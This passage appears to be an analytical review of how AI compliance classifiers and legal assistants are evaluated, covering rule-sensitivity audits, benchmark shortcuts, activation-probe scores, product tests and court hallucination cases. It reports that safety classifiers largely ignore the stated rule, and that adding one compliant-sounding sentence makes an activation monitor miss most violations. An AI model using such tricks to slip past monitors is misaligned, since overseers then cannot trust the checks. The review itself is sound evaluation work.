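Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave models a rule and a case and recorded each verdict. Then they kept the case the same and changed the rule in one of three ways. They deleted it, swapped it for a common rule from another domain, or negated it by turning "must" into "must not". If *V*(*d*, *R*) is the verdict on case *d* under rule *R*, and *R*′ is the changed rule, each test gets a score of

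*S* = 1 if *V*(*d*, *R*) ≠ *V*(*d*, *R*′), and 0 otherwise

The average of these scores is the model's *rule sensitivity*.

The researchers took up to 200 cases from each of 20 domains in OmniCompliance-100K, a dataset whose labels come from enforcement texts. The domains included the GDPR, the AI Act, US health-privacy law and the policies of online platforms.

| Model | Verdict changed: rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule negated | All three | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
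|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

Llama Guard is a safety classifier that the researchers adapted to accept legal rules. It labeled more than 98% of cases "compliant", so its verdicts could hardly change. The other four are general-purpose models.

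A low score does not always indicate a fault. If a hospital left patient records on a public website, a lawyer would know something was wrong without reading the rule, so deleting the rule need not change the verdict.

The results with swapped rules are harder to explain away. The prompt asked whether the case complied with the stated rule and allowed only "compliant" or "non-compliant". A hospital that exposes patient records does not break a rule about cryptocurrency, so a literal reader would answer "compliant". Roughly half of the cases were violations, so nearly half of the verdicts should arguably have changed, but the models changed at most 11.8%. An option to answer "this rule does not apply" might have helped.

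To test whether the models used the rule when they needed it, Sadhu and colleagues selected the cases that each model judged correctly with the rule and wrongly without it. Each general-purpose model had only 94 to 187 such cases out of about 3,950, and only six were common to all four models. Swapping the rule in these cases changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts. The researchers conclude that models track the rule closely when it matters.

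This claim seems too strong. If a model's verdicts before and after the swap were unrelated, 67% to 72% of them would still have differed, and only one of the four models changed its verdicts significantly more often than its own chance level. Negating the rule changed 33% to 52% of the verdicts, which is no more than chance would predict. Qwen's figures also imply that the rule misled it slightly more often than it helped, since deleting the rule turned about 111 wrong verdicts right and 94 right verdicts wrong.

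The prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so some models may never have seen the decisive condition. In a second experiment, limited to cases where the 70B model's verdict had never changed, the researchers supplied the full rule and told the models to quote the relevant clause before giving a verdict. No model became significantly more accurate, and Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points. The two Llama models had little room to improve, though, since they already got about 92% of these cases right.

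Rule sensitivity also depends on the dataset. On legal tasks from LegalBench, Llama 3.3 70B changed 25.5% of its verdicts but was no more accurate than chance. On ContractNLI, where the "rule" is a statement about a contract, it changed 31.8% and was 78.6% accurate. A company would therefore need to measure rule sensitivity on its own questions.

### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

The models could do without the rule partly because of the dataset, as Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues found in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team. They removed the part of each OmniCompliance case that states the outcome, such as a fine, and trained a simple classifier on word counts from the rest. It had an average AUROC of 0.90 at separating violations from compliant cases. They then tried word counts on six other public benchmarks, taking them from the case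 alone or the rule alone, so that the classifier could not compare the two:

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | AUROC of word counts |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | Verdicts that the text itself narrates | 0.98 |
| AIReg-Bench | Human experts | 0.96 |
| SafePyramid | Largely predictable from the rule's text | At least 0.90 |
| OmniCompliance | Enforcement texts | 0.90 |
| CompliBench | Narrated verdicts and other data | 0.88 |
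| FlexBench | Content moderation | 0.80 |
| IFEval | A program that checks the answer | 0.57 |

They consider the first four unsuitable for testing whether a classifier uses the rule, and the fifth borderline.

Experts labeled the 120 technical documents in AIReg-Bench for compliance with the AI Act, but a document's style still reveals a lot about its label. On OmniCompliance, a sentiment measure fitted to film reviews had an average AUROC of 0.91, presumably because descriptions of violations sound negative.

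The shortcut can be specific to one test set. A word-count classifier scored high on DynaBench when trained on other cases from the same test set, but did little better than guessing when trained on the benchmark's separate training set. Still, a vendor could report 90% accuracy on one of these benchmarks for a product that ignores the rule.

### The crossed-rule benchmark

Sadhu and colleagues built a benchmark that requires both the rule and the case. One example concerns a bank that carries out simplified checks on a dormant account containing $2,500:

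| Rule | Personal account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified checks allowed below $1,000 for personal accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones | Violation | Compliant |
| The same rule with the two limits exchanged | Compliant | Violation |

There are 200 sets of four questions across eight domains, and a program computes the labels from the numbers. In each set, each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so neither alone predicts the answer.

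A classifier that ignores the rule gives the same verdict in both rows. It always gets two of the four answers right, so it never solves a whole set, while random guessing solves 1 in 16 sets (6.25%).

| Method | AUROC | Sets with all four answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.50 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which do not receive the rule | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG, a safety classifier that does receive it | 0.54 | 1.0% |
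| Llama 3.1 8B, immediate verdict | 0.51 | 0% |
| Best classifier trained on this benchmark | 0.67 | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 0.85 | 74.4% |

The same model solved none of the sets when it had to answer at once and about three quarters when it could reason first. The researchers tested reasoning on a sample of only 40 sets, with one prompt and one run, and the 95% confidence interval is 59% to 85%. They conclude that the benchmark is solvable, but not that reasoning is always necessary or sufficient.

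The low rule sensitivity in *Verdict Without the Rule* may reflect its main prompt, which demanded a one-word answer. An adviser that reasons before answering might use the rule much more. But reasoning training also made models less likely to abstain in AbstentionBench, so a company would have to test both whether its adviser uses the rule and whether it abstains when it should.

LPG flagged 182 of 200 violations and named the right rule 91% to 95% of the time. When the researchers replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct, only 7.1% of the 182 verdicts changed. When they deleted the rule instead, 44.5% changed. A relevant rule seems to have made LPG more likely to flag a case, whatever the rule allowed. A correct citation lets a lawyer look up the article, but it doesn't prove that a compliance adviser's verdict depends on what the article says.

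Both papers come from one company's laboratory, Lexsi Labs, and mostly test small, open models. Some outside evidence is consistent with their findings. Sadhu and colleagues report that when LPG's developers removed the violated policy from the input of two other safety classifiers, the classifiers switched to "safe" only 64% and 36% of the time. They also cite Dominik Schwarz, who concluded that activation probes for harmful content detect risk in general and do not judge the context.

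The evidence on commercial models is weak. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Llama 3.1 8B on an earlier version of the test, which paired each scenario with a permissive rule and a prohibitive one. But a model could pass that version just by detecting whether the rule sounded permissive, and Sadhu and colleagues do not rely on its results.

### An activation score in new domains

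A classifier may work well on the rules its developers had in mind and fail on others. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tests this with a score that uses a language model's *activations*, the internal values it computes while reading a text. The researchers take the activations at the last token of each labelled example. They average them separately for compliant and violating examples, giving ā⁺ and ā⁻, and calculate the direction from one average to the other:

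*u* = (ā⁺ − ā⁻) / ‖ā⁺ − ā⁻‖

The bars mean length, so *u* has a length of 1. The score of a new text *x* with activations *a*(*x*) is

score(*x*) = *a*(*x*) · *u*

A higher score means a more compliant case. Suppose there are only two activations, with averages of (4, 3) for compliant examples and (1, −1) for violations. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so dividing by the length gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The two averages then score 4.8 and −0.2, and the midpoint is 2.3. A new case with activations of (2, 1) scores 2.0, which is below the midpoint, so it counts as a violation.

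Calculating the direction takes about ten pairs of labelled examples from each source, but the researchers used more labelled cases to choose the model layer and the threshold. The average AUROC on OmniCompliance was 0.95 when the examples and the test cases came from the same domain.

They next combined eleven datasets on compliance, professional advice and harmful content, left out one at a time, and tested the score on the omitted dataset. AUROC averaged 0.728, compared with 0.849 when examples from the tested dataset were available. Results for omitted datasets ranged from 0.917 for medical advice to 0.549 for legal advice. Using word counts also gave an average AUROC of 0.728, so the score generalised no better than word counts did.

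The results were worse when a whole family of datasets was left out. A direction from the compliance and advice data had an average AUROC of 0.55 on harmful content, and one from harmful content averaged 0.48 on compliance and advice. Both averages are close to chance, but the second combines very different results. The AUROC was 0.78 on OmniCompliance, 0.29 on financial advice and 0.31 on legal advice. On the two advice datasets, violations tended to look more compliant than compliant answers did. A company would need labelled cases from the new domain to know that it should reverse the score.

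The threshold did not transfer well even among the 20 regulatory domains, where the direction did. Using one domain's direction in another lowered the average AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.943. A threshold that gave a 5% false-positive rate in the first domain gave a median of 7% in the second, but more than 26% for some pairs of domains. With the threshold set to catch 95% of violations, the average false-positive rate rose from 27.7% to 34.7%, and it was at least 77% in the worst 5% of domain pairs. A company could set a separate threshold for each domain, but a question that falls under two domains would have no obvious threshold.

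Like most of the other classifiers, the activation score did not depend on the rule. Its AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with either no rule or one from the wrong domain. Removing the case instead of the rule lowered the AUROC to 0.563. On the crossed-rule benchmark, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.54.

The score can also be sensitive to irrelevant text, because it depends on the activations at the end of the input. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a case made it miss 72.4% of the violations it had caught before, compared with 3.4% for word counts. A manufacturer that ends every memo with a line about its commitment to compliance might unintentionally get better scores.

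### Training for a new set of rules

Developers can also train a classifier further when it has to cover new rules. In *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) tried to improve a classifier for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, by adding examples about the GDPR. They had 362,317 training pairs for the GDPR, each made up of a legal requirement and a contract clause, but only 394 for HIPAA.

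They measured results by the F1 score, where *P* is precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) and *R* is recall (the share of true positives that the model finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In the paper's first experiment, the best F1 was 0.86 on the GDPR and 0.56 on HIPAA. The paper describes the drop as poor generalisation from one law to the other, but it is unclear which law the models tested on HIPAA were trained on.

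They then compared ways of choosing GDPR examples that resemble HIPAA. *Importance weighting* trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart and keeps the GDPR examples that look most like HIPAA. The *Moore–Lewis* method compares how well a language model of each domain predicts each example. Adding all the GDPR data gave an F1 of 0.70 on the HIPAA test. Importance weighting reached 0.81 with the best 5% of the data but fell to 0.63 with 75%. Moore–Lewis rose from 0.73 with 5% to 0.87 with 50%.

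Adding data from the wrong domain can make a classifier worse, which is known as *negative transfer*. Most methods did worst with 10% to 20% of the GDPR data. One useful GDPR clause covered shutting down inactive sessions after a set period, which matches HIPAA's requirement for automatic logoff. A less useful clause resembled a HIPAA text only because both contained a version of "may include but not be limited to". The less useful pair shared more words than the useful one (35% against 24%), so shared legal phrasing is a poor sign that two rules are related.

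A company could also overestimate the benefit. With 5% of the data, importance weighting had an F1 of 0.97 on the validation set, which overlapped with the data used for selection, but 0.81 on the test set. The study covers one direction of transfer, ten HIPAA requirements and two laws that both protect personal data. Transfer from device law to export control could be harder.

In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that does not require labelled examples for each new policy. They started with 3,120 documents from Chinese financial regulators and used a large language model to extract prohibited behaviours and write questions about them. For each improper question, such as "How to fabricate financial statements", the model also wrote a similar but proper one, such as "How to identify fabricated financial statements". These pairs make it harder for a classifier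 to rely on single words.

FinGuard, which has 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 90.2 out of 100 for recognising improper questions, compared with 78.7 for the best competing model. But 73% of the test questions were improper, so a classifier that flagged every question would score about 84. The test of chatbot answers is more convincing, because flagging every answer would score about 47. On that test, FinGuard scored 85.4 and its best competitor 73.5.

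To adapt FinGuard to unfamiliar policies, Dou and colleagues trained it by *self-play* on ten documents from new sources. The model writes proper and improper questions about the policies under one prompt and classifies them under another. The question writer gets the highest reward when the classifier is right about half the time, which keeps the questions difficult. On 100 new questions, F1 rose from 68.42 to 93.62.

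All 100 questions were improper, so precision was 100%, and the F1 scores correspond to catching 52 questions before the training and 88 after it. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100, and the test cannot show whether FinGuard also began to flag more proper questions. The test covered only one category, consumer rights. FinGuard needed further training on the policies, so the result does not show that a classifier can read a new law and apply it.

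### Moving between domains and combining them

These transfer experiments test whether a classifier can switch from one set of rules to another, but not whether it can combine two sets, as a cross-domain interaction requires.

Rule-sensitivity audits do not test whether a classifier has received all the relevant laws. A classifier that received only the AI Act's cybersecurity shortcut could apply it carefully, pass the audit and still wrongly approve a heart monitor, because the exclusion of medical devices is in another law.

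Some newer tests ask models to combine rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, present a benchmark of more than 4,435 expert-reviewed questions based on Chinese and EU rules for AI. Some are dilemmas in which following one law means breaking another. Each question has a list of points the answer must include, worth 60% of the score, and a list of points it must avoid, worth 40%. A blank answer would score 40% because it avoids everything on the second list, so readers cannot tell from the score alone whether a model recognised the conflict or merely said little.

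The crossed-rule design could be adapted to test an interaction more directly. Every question would include the AI Act's shortcut and a product that meets its conditions. Half would also include the real exclusion of medical devices from the Cyber Resilience Act, and the other half an invented provision that excludes everything except medical devices:

| Exclusion supplied | Heart monitor | Another high-risk AI product that is not a medical device |
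|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Shortcut unavailable | Shortcut available |
| Everything except medical devices | Shortcut available | Shortcut unavailable |

Neither the product nor the exclusion alone would predict the answer, so a system would have to connect them to get all four right. This would measure whether the system can use a connecting rule. To measure whether it notices that such a rule is missing, the company could then repeat the test without either exclusion and count a flag or a request for the Cyber Resilience Act's scope as correct.

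## Tests and public records of finished legal and regulatory assistants

The compliance classifiers in those audits were standalone models. A commercial compliance assistant combines a language model with a document collection, a search system and the vendor's instructions, and any of these parts could make the product better or worse at detecting unfamiliar questions. Vendors seldom reveal how the parts work, so outsiders mostly test the whole product by asking it questions and scoring the answers.

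### Legal research tools

In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in one of the company's Westlaw AI research tools. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal publishers' claims of this kind with 202 questions about US law. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not select the ones that the products got wrong, and scored every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support. It counted as incomplete if it was a refusal, did not address the question or gave no citations.

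| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | About 1 in 6 |

Ask Practical Law AI gave many incomplete answers because it searches only articles by its publisher's own lawyers. But close to half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, so a product can decline often and still be unreliable when it answers.

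None of the question categories covered interactions between domains, but some errors involved applying one rule in place of another. For example, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model's training data may contain far more text about a general rule than about a special rule that conflicts with it, and that the model may follow its training even when the search has found the special rule. In the heart-monitor example, the AI Act's cybersecurity shortcut would be the general rule, and the exclusion of medical devices would be the special rule.

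The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2024, so the results describe old products. People still quote them as current, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) did in June 2026. Newer models do not necessarily hallucinate less. Demir cites a 2026 study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o model from mid-2024.

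Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a later product test, reports more favourable results. Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law, one of which was later discarded. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. These scores include partial credit, so we cannot compare them directly with the hallucination rates from 2024.

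The most relevant result is that systems scored 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that required the law of more than one jurisdiction than on the others. Only ChatGPT did equally well on both kinds. A question that compares the same kind of law in several states is easier to recognise as needing several sets of rules than one that links device law to export control, but the system must still find those rules and combine them.

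The evidence is limited, though. One of the 14 questions covered all 50 states, and Counsel Stack timed out on it. If a product averages 78% on the other 13 questions, a zero on this one lowers its average to about 72%, which would account for nearly 6 points of the 14-point difference. The prompts also specified where to look, for example "Search federal case law to answer this question". The test therefore did not measure whether a product can work out which laws apply, as a compliance adviser must.

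ChatGPT and Midpage each explained eight times that they could not find the right documents, and Alexi did so twice. Together, these explanations made up about 2% of all responses, and evaluators could give them partial credit. Vals AI does not report whether the products declined the questions they would otherwise have got wrong. The question that Vals AI discarded had the wrong jurisdiction in it by mistake, which three of the four AI products and the lawyers noticed.

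Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested, and it lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. The published scores may therefore be higher on average than those of all the products tested.

### The EU AI Act challenge

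The contest described in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) comes closer to the heart-monitor manufacturer's situation. It had 110 open questions about the AI Act. One author wrote the questions, partly from drafts by a small language model, and another reviewed them. The company regenold ran the contest and paid for the research, and all three authors list it as an affiliation. The company contacted about 50 organisations, and five entered an assistant. After seeing their results, entrants could choose to remain anonymous, and the two with the lowest overall scores did.

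The contest also included three general-purpose baselines. Two used OpenAI's gpt-5.5, one with web search and the other with a basic retrieval system that fetched five excerpts from the Act. The third was a search-based model from a company the paper does not name.

Each question had up to five criteria that a correct answer had to meet. For example, an answer about when a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" had to mention high-impact capabilities, the computing threshold at which the Act presumes them, the Commission's power to designate a model, and the fact that either route is enough. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 judged whether an answer met each criterion, and repeated every judgment three times. A person checked 50 judgments and agreed with all of them, but 15 concerned tone.

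The overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures. Two cover the correctness of the answer, two the correctness of the cited provisions, and the others cover the length of the answer, the number of unnecessary references, tone and speed. The table gives overall scores calculated from the published measures, along with the stricter measure of correctness, which requires an answer to meet every criterion:

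| System | Overall score | Every criterion met | Every criterion met, after pushback | Expected provisions cited, including the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 92 | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Ansvar AI | 87 | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| gpt-5.5 with retrieval | 84 | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| gpt-5.5 with web search | 83 | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 76 | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
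| Unnamed search-based model | 71 | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous company | 65 | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Anonymous university laboratory | 61 | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% |

Virgolin and colleagues emphasise that two specialist assistants beat all three baselines overall. The assistants' lead came mostly from shorter answers and more precise references. On the strict measure of correctness, the top four systems differed by only about one question, which is worth 0.9 percentage points. Precise references save a lawyer time, but the contest gives little evidence that the specialist products got the law right more often than gpt-5.5 with a basic search.

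In the "pushback" version, the question followed a long conversation about the Act. After the system answered, the simulated user replied that the answer might contain hallucinations and asked again, and only the second answer counted. Some of the weaker systems improved, perhaps because the reply led them to recheck the first answer. A developer could try this as a simple detector, flagging questions where the system changes its answer after a challenge, but the paper does not report how often answers changed or whether the changes predicted errors.

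Tone did not help identify bad answers. The judge found the language suitably professional and clear in 99.2% of cases, but the weakest system met every criterion on fewer than two thirds of the questions.

#### Questions that involved a second law

At least two of the 110 questions involved another law. One concerned an industrial robot with an AI module that slows it down near people. The robot falls under the Machinery Regulation, and a notified body has already assessed it. The systems had to say whether the AI module needs a separate assessment under the AI Act and whether the manufacturer must register it in the EU database. Like the question about procedures for medical devices, this one crosses domains. Each of the eight systems answered it twice, and 15 of the 16 answers missed at least one expected reference.

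That figure does not show that the systems misunderstood how the laws interact. Pharos Labs, for example, cited the expected article on assessment but cited another article instead of the expected one on the database. Both expected articles were in the AI Act, and the required format had no way to indicate another law, so a system that correctly cited the Machinery Regulation could not have received credit.

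The other question was when Article 10(5) of the original Act lets a provider use sensitive personal data to detect bias. It resembles the manufacturer's question about reusing patients' heart recordings. The judge found at least one criterion unmet in 36 of 48 judgments, and the paper highlights the criterion of compliance with data-protection law, such as the GDPR. Pharos Labs mentioned access controls and confidentiality but not data-protection law. This is a small but direct example of how systems can explain one law and omit another that also applies. The question mentioned only the AI Act, so some systems may have treated other laws as outside its scope.

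#### Penalties for doubt

The contest did not measure abstention. A system that declined to answer would have failed the criteria just like one that gave a wrong answer, and some criteria also penalised justified doubt.

Two questions asked whether an AI system is high-risk if it performs a limited task, such as removing duplicate information, for a use listed in Annex III. The expected answer was a clear "no", and "not necessarily" counted as a failure. Systems failed one question in 45 of 48 judgments and the other in 43 of 48.

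But "not necessarily" seems to be the better answer. According to the conversation the researchers wrote for the pushback version, an Annex III system can avoid high-risk status if it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. The question about duplicates does not rule out profiling. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference. Together, the two questions are worth 1.8 percentage points, more than the difference between the first four systems on strict correctness. A company that chose a system by this measure alone could end up with the more overconfident one.

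The judge may also mark an answer as correct if it meets all the criteria but adds a false statement. The benchmark covers the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the July amendments, so a high score does not mean that an assistant knows the current deadlines.

Difficulty is one possible basis for choosing which questions to send to an expert. Systems missed at least one criterion in 31% of cases when the annotator had rated the question hard, compared with about 16% for medium questions and 17% for easy ones. But hard questions also had more criteria, and after the researchers controlled for this, the relationship between difficulty and errors was no longer statistically significant.

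### Export control

Tests of AI on export control, one of the domains in the heart-monitor example, are at an early stage. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a small trial in which the institute asked Claude Opus 4.8 to find the code that determines which US export rules apply to an item. The institute gave the model some example questions and a tool for looking up federal regulations.

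The model combined the list of controlled items with definitions from another part of the regulations, converted units correctly and identified an Nvidia circuit board from a picture. It also relied on hints, in one case the match between the technical values in the description and the thresholds for a particular code. A manufacturer's data sheet would contain many irrelevant values, so IAPS recommends testing with real documents and unusual items.

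IAPS gives no accuracy rate and does not discuss whether the model's answers indicated uncertainty. The trial therefore shows that a current model can do some of these classifications, but not how often it fails. Combining two parts of the same regulations is also easier than connecting export control with device law, because the set of rules to search is clear from the start.

IAPS argues that no errors are acceptable and that checking a classification takes as much work as making one. In that case, a detector would save labour only if people could safely leave the answers it doesn't flag unchecked.

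### Questions to government

Members of the public also ask AI systems which rules apply to them. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) contains 22,066 questions and answers that a language model wrote from 2,781 pages of the UK government's website. The questions cover 16 subjects, including tax, benefits and immigration, and are written as if by people of different ages, incomes and levels of education.

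The evaluation covered 11 models, most of them tested on 7,355 questions and the ChatGPT models on 500. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into claims and checked them against the expected answer. The final score is F1, with precision calculated over the tested model's claims and recall over the expected facts.

Without examples in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, but the models abstained on at most 1.37% of questions. Even these rates may be too high, because the program that counted abstentions mislabelled about 0.67% of ordinary answers as abstentions. Only Kimi K2's rate was clearly above that. Kimi K2 also had the lowest score, so it may have declined some questions because it did not know the answer. Adding three examples to the prompt raised most models' abstention rates, but none went above 1.6%.

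The scores may be generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average F1 score, 0.87, although its answers contained almost 17 more claims than the expected answers. Suppose an expected answer has 15 facts and a model makes 32 claims, 15 of which match those facts. The model has covered every fact, but only 47% of its claims are supported, so its F1 score is 0.64. Haiku's higher score suggests that the judge accepted many of the extra claims, either because they restated expected facts or because the judge was too lenient.

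Low abstention is not necessarily a fault here, because every question has an answer on a government page. But the models gave almost no warning when they were wrong. The design also discourages referrals, a form of caution that matters in compliance. Majithia and colleagues adjusted the question-writing prompts so that the expected answers would not refer people to other authorities unnecessarily, but a user whose question crosses domains may need a referral to a second specialist.

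Each question came from a single page, so the benchmark was not designed to test interactions between subjects such as immigration status and benefits. It also tested models without access to the website. The results therefore do not apply directly to a finished assistant such as GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot whose requirements the British government has researched. Such a system could search current pages before answering, but the checks on retrieved passages would still need to detect missing information.

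### Errors that reached a court

Public records show what happens after someone relies on a wrong answer. The largest collection of such cases is probably *AI Hallucination Cases*, maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin has developed a citation checker that he demonstrates to interested readers, so he benefits from attention to the problem.

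According to Demir, the collection grew from 1,455 cases in May 2026 to 2,203 in October, and 1,264 of the October total were from 2026. In 933 matters, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for a claim that it does not support. These miscitations resemble a failed cross-domain answer more than invented cases do, because an adviser that approved the heart monitor's cybersecurity shortcut would also cite a real provision that does not support its conclusion.

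One of the earliest entries is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents for an injury claim against an airline and submitted at least six decisions that did not exist. After the court questioned them, they supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, partly because they had stood by the false cases.

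The dispute crossed two domains, because the lawyers argued that the airline's bankruptcy had paused a time limit under an aviation treaty. Charlotin's entry does not mention this. His table has columns for the AI tool, the type of error and the penalty, but none for the user's question, the domains involved or any warning from the system. A reader would have to search each case's court documents for these details, and even those documents may not include the conversation with the AI.

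Some of these cases also involve specialist legal products. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* describes a US attorney who relied on Lexis+ AI and quoted the vendor's assurance about accurate citations. The attorney was later fined $3,500. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

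The collection does not show which tools are safest. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed Charlotin's cases up to October 2025 and found that most did not name the tool. Half of the cases that named one involved ChatGPT, but this may only mean that more people use it. Small or single-lawyer practices made up 90% of the law firms, perhaps because larger firms use AI less for this work, use better products, or have more colleagues who catch mistakes before a filing.

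### Chatbots and company policies

In the best-known chatbot case, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against Air Canada in February 2024. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline did not allow retroactive claims. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

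A similar error occurred in April 2025, when a support bot at the software company Cursor told a developer that each subscription was limited to one device. The company had no such policy, and a co-founder corrected the answer publicly.

Each answer concerned one company's own rules, so neither required combining several bodies of law. PYMNTS does not mention either chatbot indicating uncertainty. It concludes that both systems failed to detect that they lacked the answer, but the evidence is weak. The Air Canada chatbot could have given the same advice if an employee had written a mistaken script. PYMNTS does not explain how the chatbot produced its answer, so the case does not show whether the question was unfamiliar to the system.

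### What gets into the records

These records include only errors that someone noticed and omit how many questions the systems answered correctly. The rise in court cases could mean that the tools make more mistakes, that more people use them, or that judges check citations more carefully.

Some kinds of error are also easier to notice than others. A lawyer can discover that a cited case does not exist by searching for it. A missed exception in a second law is harder to notice, because every citation may be real and every quotation accurate. Suppose AI systems make 100 errors of each kind, and people discover 80 of the invented cases but only 10 of the missed exceptions. Invented cases will then appear in the record eight times as often, even though both errors are equally common.

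Compliance advice may be even harder to find in public records because much of it never reaches a court. If an adviser wrongly tells the heart monitor's manufacturer that it qualifies for the cybersecurity shortcut, the mistake might surface in an audit, after a security breach or not at all. A company could learn more from its own records by logging every question, the domains involved and any flag, then having specialists check a random sample of the unflagged answers.

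## Thresholds, human review and legal duties

Each flag takes a specialist time to review, and a missed interaction can lead to wrong advice. When a company sets a detector's threshold, it therefore decides how much review to pay for and how many errors to accept.

### A year of flags

Suppose an AI adviser receives 10,000 questions a year. Of these, 200 contain an uncovered interaction, and the detector catches 95% of them. The workload then depends on the false-positive rate:

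| | False-positive rate of 30% | False-positive rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered interactions flagged | 190 | 190 |
| Ordinary questions flagged | 2,940 | 490 |
| Total flags | 3,130 | 680 |
| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 28% |
| Uncovered interactions missed | 10 | 10 |

If each flag takes an hour to review, the first detector creates work for about two full-time specialists, and the second for less than half of one.

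The columns describe two different detectors. A company with only one has to accept more misses to get fewer false alarms. Suppose raising the first detector's threshold cuts its false-positive rate from 30% to 5% but also its detection rate from 95% to 80%. Flags fall from 3,130 to 650, and missed interactions rise from 10 to 40. The company does 2,480 fewer reviews but misses 30 more interactions, or about one for every 83 reviews avoided.

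The higher threshold is cheaper if a wrong answer costs as much as 50 reviews, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule. If a wrong answer cost as much as 100 reviews, the lower threshold would be cheaper, assuming the adviser gets every missed question wrong. If the adviser got half of those questions right, a wrong answer would have to cost more than about 165 reviews for the lower threshold to be cheaper.

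### Why the threshold needs labelled examples

This calculation requires the detection rate at each threshold, which is the hardest number to obtain. A developer can estimate the false-positive rate from last year's questions, since nearly all of them are ordinary. But to estimate the detection rate, the developer needs examples of uncovered interactions and must count how many score above the threshold.

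Reviewers cannot tell from the flags alone what share of uncovered interactions the detector caught. Suppose they work through 680 flags and confirm 190 uncovered interactions. Those 190 would be 95% of the total if the year's questions contained 200 such interactions, but 32% if they contained 600.

A handful of labelled examples is not enough either. If the detector catches all 20 interactions in a test, its true detection rate could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to support a claim of at least 95%. Specialists would need to read about 2,950 random questions, of which 2% contain an interaction, to find that many.

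Lawyers could write the examples instead, which would be much quicker. But their examples might score differently from the questions engineers send, and would include only interactions the lawyers had thought of. Borrowing a threshold from another domain is also unsafe, because thresholds transferred poorly in the audits of compliance classifiers.

### Estimating what the detector missed

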